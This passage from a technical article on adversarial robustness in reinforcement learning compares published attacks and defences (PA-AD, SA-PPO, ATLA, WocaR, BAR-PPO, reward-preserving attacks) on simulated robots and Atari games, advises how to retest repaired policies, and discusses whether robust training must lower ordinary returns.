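| ATLA with memory | Zhang | 3,920 | 3,219 | not run |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | Zhang | 3,842 | 3,239 | not run |
| PPO | Li | 4,662 | 719 | 336 |
| SA-PPO | Li | 4,875 | 2,775 | 997 |
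| WocaR-PPO | Li | 4,226 | 2,385 | 1,064 |

RARL is missing because its attacker pushes the robot instead of changing what it observes. Neither study trained RARL agents, and a good result against one kind of attack would be little evidence of robustness to the other.

The two SA-PPO agents did about equally well before PA-AD, so the studies seem roughly comparable. With the penalty alone, the Walker2d agent lost no return in ordinary use and kept more than half of it under the first set of attacks. ATLA with memory was more robust, but when not attacked it earned 12% less than PPO. These results don't show whether it would also have been more robust against PA-AD.

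### Stronger attacks on policies called robust

Before PA-AD existed, anyone testing Li's SA-PPO agent on Walker2d would have estimated its worst-case return at 2,775. PA-AD cut the return to 997, although individual episodes varied widely. The policy was the same in both tests, so the earlier estimate of its worst-case return had been too high.

Zhang's learned attacker had already lowered the estimates for regularised policies, which are trained with a penalty on changes of action. On Ant, SA-PPO's reward was 3,412 under the strongest earlier attack and 2,511 under the learned attacker. The differences were small on HalfCheetah (3,283 against 3,028) and Hopper (1,130 against 1,076).

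Atari policies show the same pattern. Liang and colleagues attacked SA-DQN agents with changes of up to 3/255 per pixel. In BankHeist, PGD lowered the agent's score only from 1,245 to 1,176, but PA-AD lowered it to 489. RADIAL-DQN, another agent trained to respond smoothly, scored 1,176 under PGD and 508 under PA-AD. WocaR-DQN scored 754 under PA-AD. In Pong, however, SA-DQN scored 18.7 out of 21 under PA-AD. Some regularised policies withstand the stronger attack, but the result under PGD doesn't show which ones.

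No single attack is strongest against every policy. In Li's tests on Hopper, PA-AD did the most damage to SA-PPO, Zhang's learned attacker to RADIAL-PPO, and the older Robust Sarsa attack to WocaR-PPO. PA-AD left WocaR-PPO with 2,124 points, while Robust Sarsa left it with 1,171. A tester who ran only PA-AD, the newest attack, would have overestimated WocaR-PPO's worst-case score by 81%.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) retested policies trained in the style of RARL by training new attackers against each finished policy, using ten seeds. The RARL policies coped fairly well with random noise in their actions but did worse against the new attackers than policies trained with ROLAH, the paper's own method. ROLAH trains against a group of attackers and updates only those that currently do the most damage. A variant that updated the whole group did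 badly even against the worst attacker in that group, so having many attackers is not enough by itself.

A repaired policy can also remain sensitive to kinds of perturbation that its training didn't include. Liang and colleagues cite Korkmaz, who concluded this about adversarially trained agents. Their own method, WocaR, later had the same problem when an agent trained with it did worse against slowly changing sensor errors than against errors that could change freely.

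Separately trained policies may share some of these weaknesses, as the 2017 Atari policies did. A tester can check for shared weaknesses with little extra work by reusing perturbations computed on the repaired policy's predecessor or on other policies for the same task. But a repaired policy that resists these perturbations may still have new weaknesses.

### Retesting a repaired policy

The developer should freeze the repaired policy and give it to a tester whose attackers played no part in the repair. The tester begins with the original attack, because a repair that fails this test has not fixed even the known problem. Passing shows little beyond the policy's ability to handle the attacks it trained on.

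The tester then trains new attackers against the repaired policy, using several seeds and methods. The tester should report the policy's lowest return, or its highest failure rate, against any of these attackers within the budget.

The attack also has to suit the defence. SA training reduces large changes in the policy's actions, so an attack designed to cause such changes is a poor test of it. In Li's experiments on Walker2d, the maximal action difference attack lowered SA-PPO's return only from 4,875 to 4,833. If the repair added memory or a filter, the attacker should train against the policy with that addition in place.

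The tester next tries the repaired policy under conditions that the repair did not use. For the balancing robot, these could include smaller and larger sensor errors, errors that drift slowly, pushes to the torso, and a slippery floor. No policy withstands everything, so the tester should choose conditions that the robot might meet in use.

Finally, the tester repeats the ordinary tests on both the old and the repaired policy, with the same starting positions. Suppose 1,000 episodes of each test give these fall rates:

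| Test | Old policy | Repaired policy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Original attacker | 18% | 1% |
| Worst of the new attackers | 18% | 9% |
| Sideways pushes | 4% | 7% |

The repair halved the fall rate under sensor errors, though testing with the original attacker alone suggested an eighteenfold improvement. It also made the robot worse at handling pushes. The first row compares two falls with five, a difference that could easily be chance. With 10,000 episodes for each policy, the same rates would give 20 and 50 falls, and the tester could be fairly sure that the repair had made ordinary falls more common.

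If the developer then trains against the new attackers, the tester needs another new set, as the retrained versions of KataGo showed.

### How much ordinary performance the repair costs

To measure the performance lost by using the max-min objective, Li and colleagues trained PPO agents with and without an attacker. They also added a third method of their own, BAR-PPO. Each cell in the table gives the return without an attack, followed by the lowest return under six attacks.

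| Robot | Ordinary training | Max-min training | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Max-min training raised the worst return on every robot but reduced ordinary returns by 32% on Hopper to 72% on HalfCheetah. Measuring only the percentage of return lost under attack can make such an agent look better than it is. The max-min agent for Ant lost only about 4% under the worst attack, but its return was already low without one, and BAR-PPO earned far more both with and without an attack.

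The max-min agent for Hopper had a higher return under the critic attack (3,156) than without an attack (2,101). The same weights could therefore reach a higher return than they did in ordinary conditions, so at least part of the lost return wasn't necessary for robustness.

Li and colleagues think that strong attackers cause the loss by making the objective harder to climb. Training changes the weights in small steps, each chosen to raise the return, and stops when no small step helps. A strong attacker lowers the return a lot wherever the policy is fragile. This can cut a good robust policy off from the point where training started. In this example, a policy has one adjustable weight with five settings, and training moves to a neighbouring setting whenever that raises the return:

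| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 400 | 500 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Weaker attack | 380 | 450 | 480 | 650 | 950 |
| Strongest attack | 350 | 420 | 150 | 500 | 900 |

Training against the strongest attack moves from setting 1 to setting 2, which has a worst-case return of 420 and an ordinary return of 500. It stops there because setting 3 is worse. Training against the weaker attack continues to setting 5, which earns 900 even under the strongest attack. In a task with two states and two actions, Li and colleagues found that training from about a third of starting policies got stuck at a poor policy in this way.

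BAR-PPO therefore trains against a weaker attacker that looks for the largest change in the policy's action probabilities rather than the lowest return. It also mixes in some ordinary training. Compared with max-min training, training against the weaker attacker alone raised ordinary returns by 75% to 156% and worst-case returns by 4% to 209%. On HalfCheetah, the ordinary return was still only about 3,600, compared with 5,048 for ordinary training, so the mixing accounts for much of BAR-PPO's final result.

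A better search for failures may not always give a better repair. The robots learned little from the critic attack because it was too weak, but in Li's experiments, training against the strongest attack also worked poorly. The final test doesn't involve this trade-off, because no policy is trained on it.

### Attacks that keep the task solvable

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026) adjusts the attacker's strength to the situation. If an agent has to cross a narrow bridge, false readings on the bridge may make crossing impossible, while the same errors on open ground do little harm. A single limit on the size of the errors is therefore too strict in one place or too loose in the other.

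The method allows an attack only if it leaves enough of the return within reach:

Q_attack(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α · ( Q_clean(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a) )

Each Q is the best return a policy can get after adapting to the attack in question, or to no attack for Q_clean. If an agent on the bridge could earn 100 without an attack and 0 under the worst one, then α = 0.6 requires that the agent still be able to earn at least 60 under the attack. With α = 1 the attack may not reduce the best achievable return at all, and with α = 0 only the usual budget limits it.

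α also determines how much the agent will give up for safety. Roughly, it chooses a safer action if the gain in the worst case is more than α / (1 − α) times the loss in ordinary use. With α = 0.6 this factor is 1.5, so a detour that loses 10 points in ordinary use has to improve the worst case by more than 15.

In practice nobody knows these best returns, so a network estimates them from the performance of a slightly older copy of the policy. At each step, the program checks 40 attack sizes, each three quarters of the one before, and finds the largest that satisfies the condition. It then draws the attack's size at random, with a 99% chance of being within this limit. Most attacks are much weaker, and their average size is about a fifth of the limit.

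The experiments started from a trained HalfCheetah agent and continued its training for 30 million steps with attacks on its observations. Agents trained with attacks of one fixed size did well at that size but not at much smaller or larger ones. Drawing the size at random from the permitted range gave broader protection. The adaptive method with α = 0.6 did better than random sizes across the range and kept more of the ordinary return.

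This evidence is weaker than Li's. It covers one robot, with three seeds per setting. The final tests used random noise and two single-step gradient attacks, the same kinds used in training. An attacker that learns over whole episodes, like Zhang's or PA-AD, might still find serious weaknesses.

### Whether the loss is inherent

Researchers disagree about whether a robust policy has to perform worse in ordinary use. The 2020 paper that introduced the penalty on changes of action showed that, under attack, there may be no single policy that is best from every state, and gave an example where the best ordinary policy is the worst one under attack. Li and colleagues argue that in most practical tasks the same policy can be best both in ordinary use and under attack. They assume the attacker can only make changes that leave the best action the same, so the best ordinary policy is also the best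 robust policy, and any loss in performance comes from training that failed to find it.

Both results are correct under their own assumptions, so the disagreement is about which assumptions fit real tasks. Suppose the balancing robot should step forward when it leans forward by 0.02 and back when it leans back by 0.02. With sensor errors of up to 0.01, the readings for the two cases never overlap, and one policy can be right in both. With errors of up to 0.04, an attacker can make the sensor read zero in both cases. A policy that receives only this reading must respond the same way to both, so it will sometimes be wrong however well the developer trains it. A policy with memory or a second sensor may be able to tell the two cases apart, as one with memory did in Zhang's grid world.

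Exact solutions of small problems show that both kinds of loss exist. In Li's two-state task, the best ordinary policy and the best robust policy are the same, so the agents that got stuck lost return only because of how they were trained. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* solved a grid world exactly for an attacker with a large budget for altering the agent's movements. The best policy against that attacker avoided the path to the goal. Better training could not have recovered this loss, because that policy was already optimal for the objective.

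For the simulated robots at the usual limits, the results favour Li's explanation. BAR-PPO agents got higher returns than ordinarily trained agents on Hopper and Walker2d, and returns only 4% lower on HalfCheetah and 7% lower on Ant. Zhang's basic ATLA agents and Li's max-min agents were trained for nearly the same objective, but Zhang's lost 30% of their ordinary return on Walker2d and Li's lost 55%. On HalfCheetah, the losses were 24% and 72%. Zhang's agents also kept more return under the attacks that both studies ran on these two robots. Differences in training time or settings may explain these gaps, but the size of an inherent loss would not depend on them.

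However, none of these agents is close to the ideal in Li's theory. BAR-PPO still lost between 34% and 64% of its return under the worst attack. A policy that earns full returns with or without an attack may exist for these robots, but nobody has found one. A developer whose repaired robot performs worse can investigate by lowering ε in training. If the loss disappears once the permitted errors are too small to make situations that need different actions look alike, a more accurate sensor may help more than another training method.
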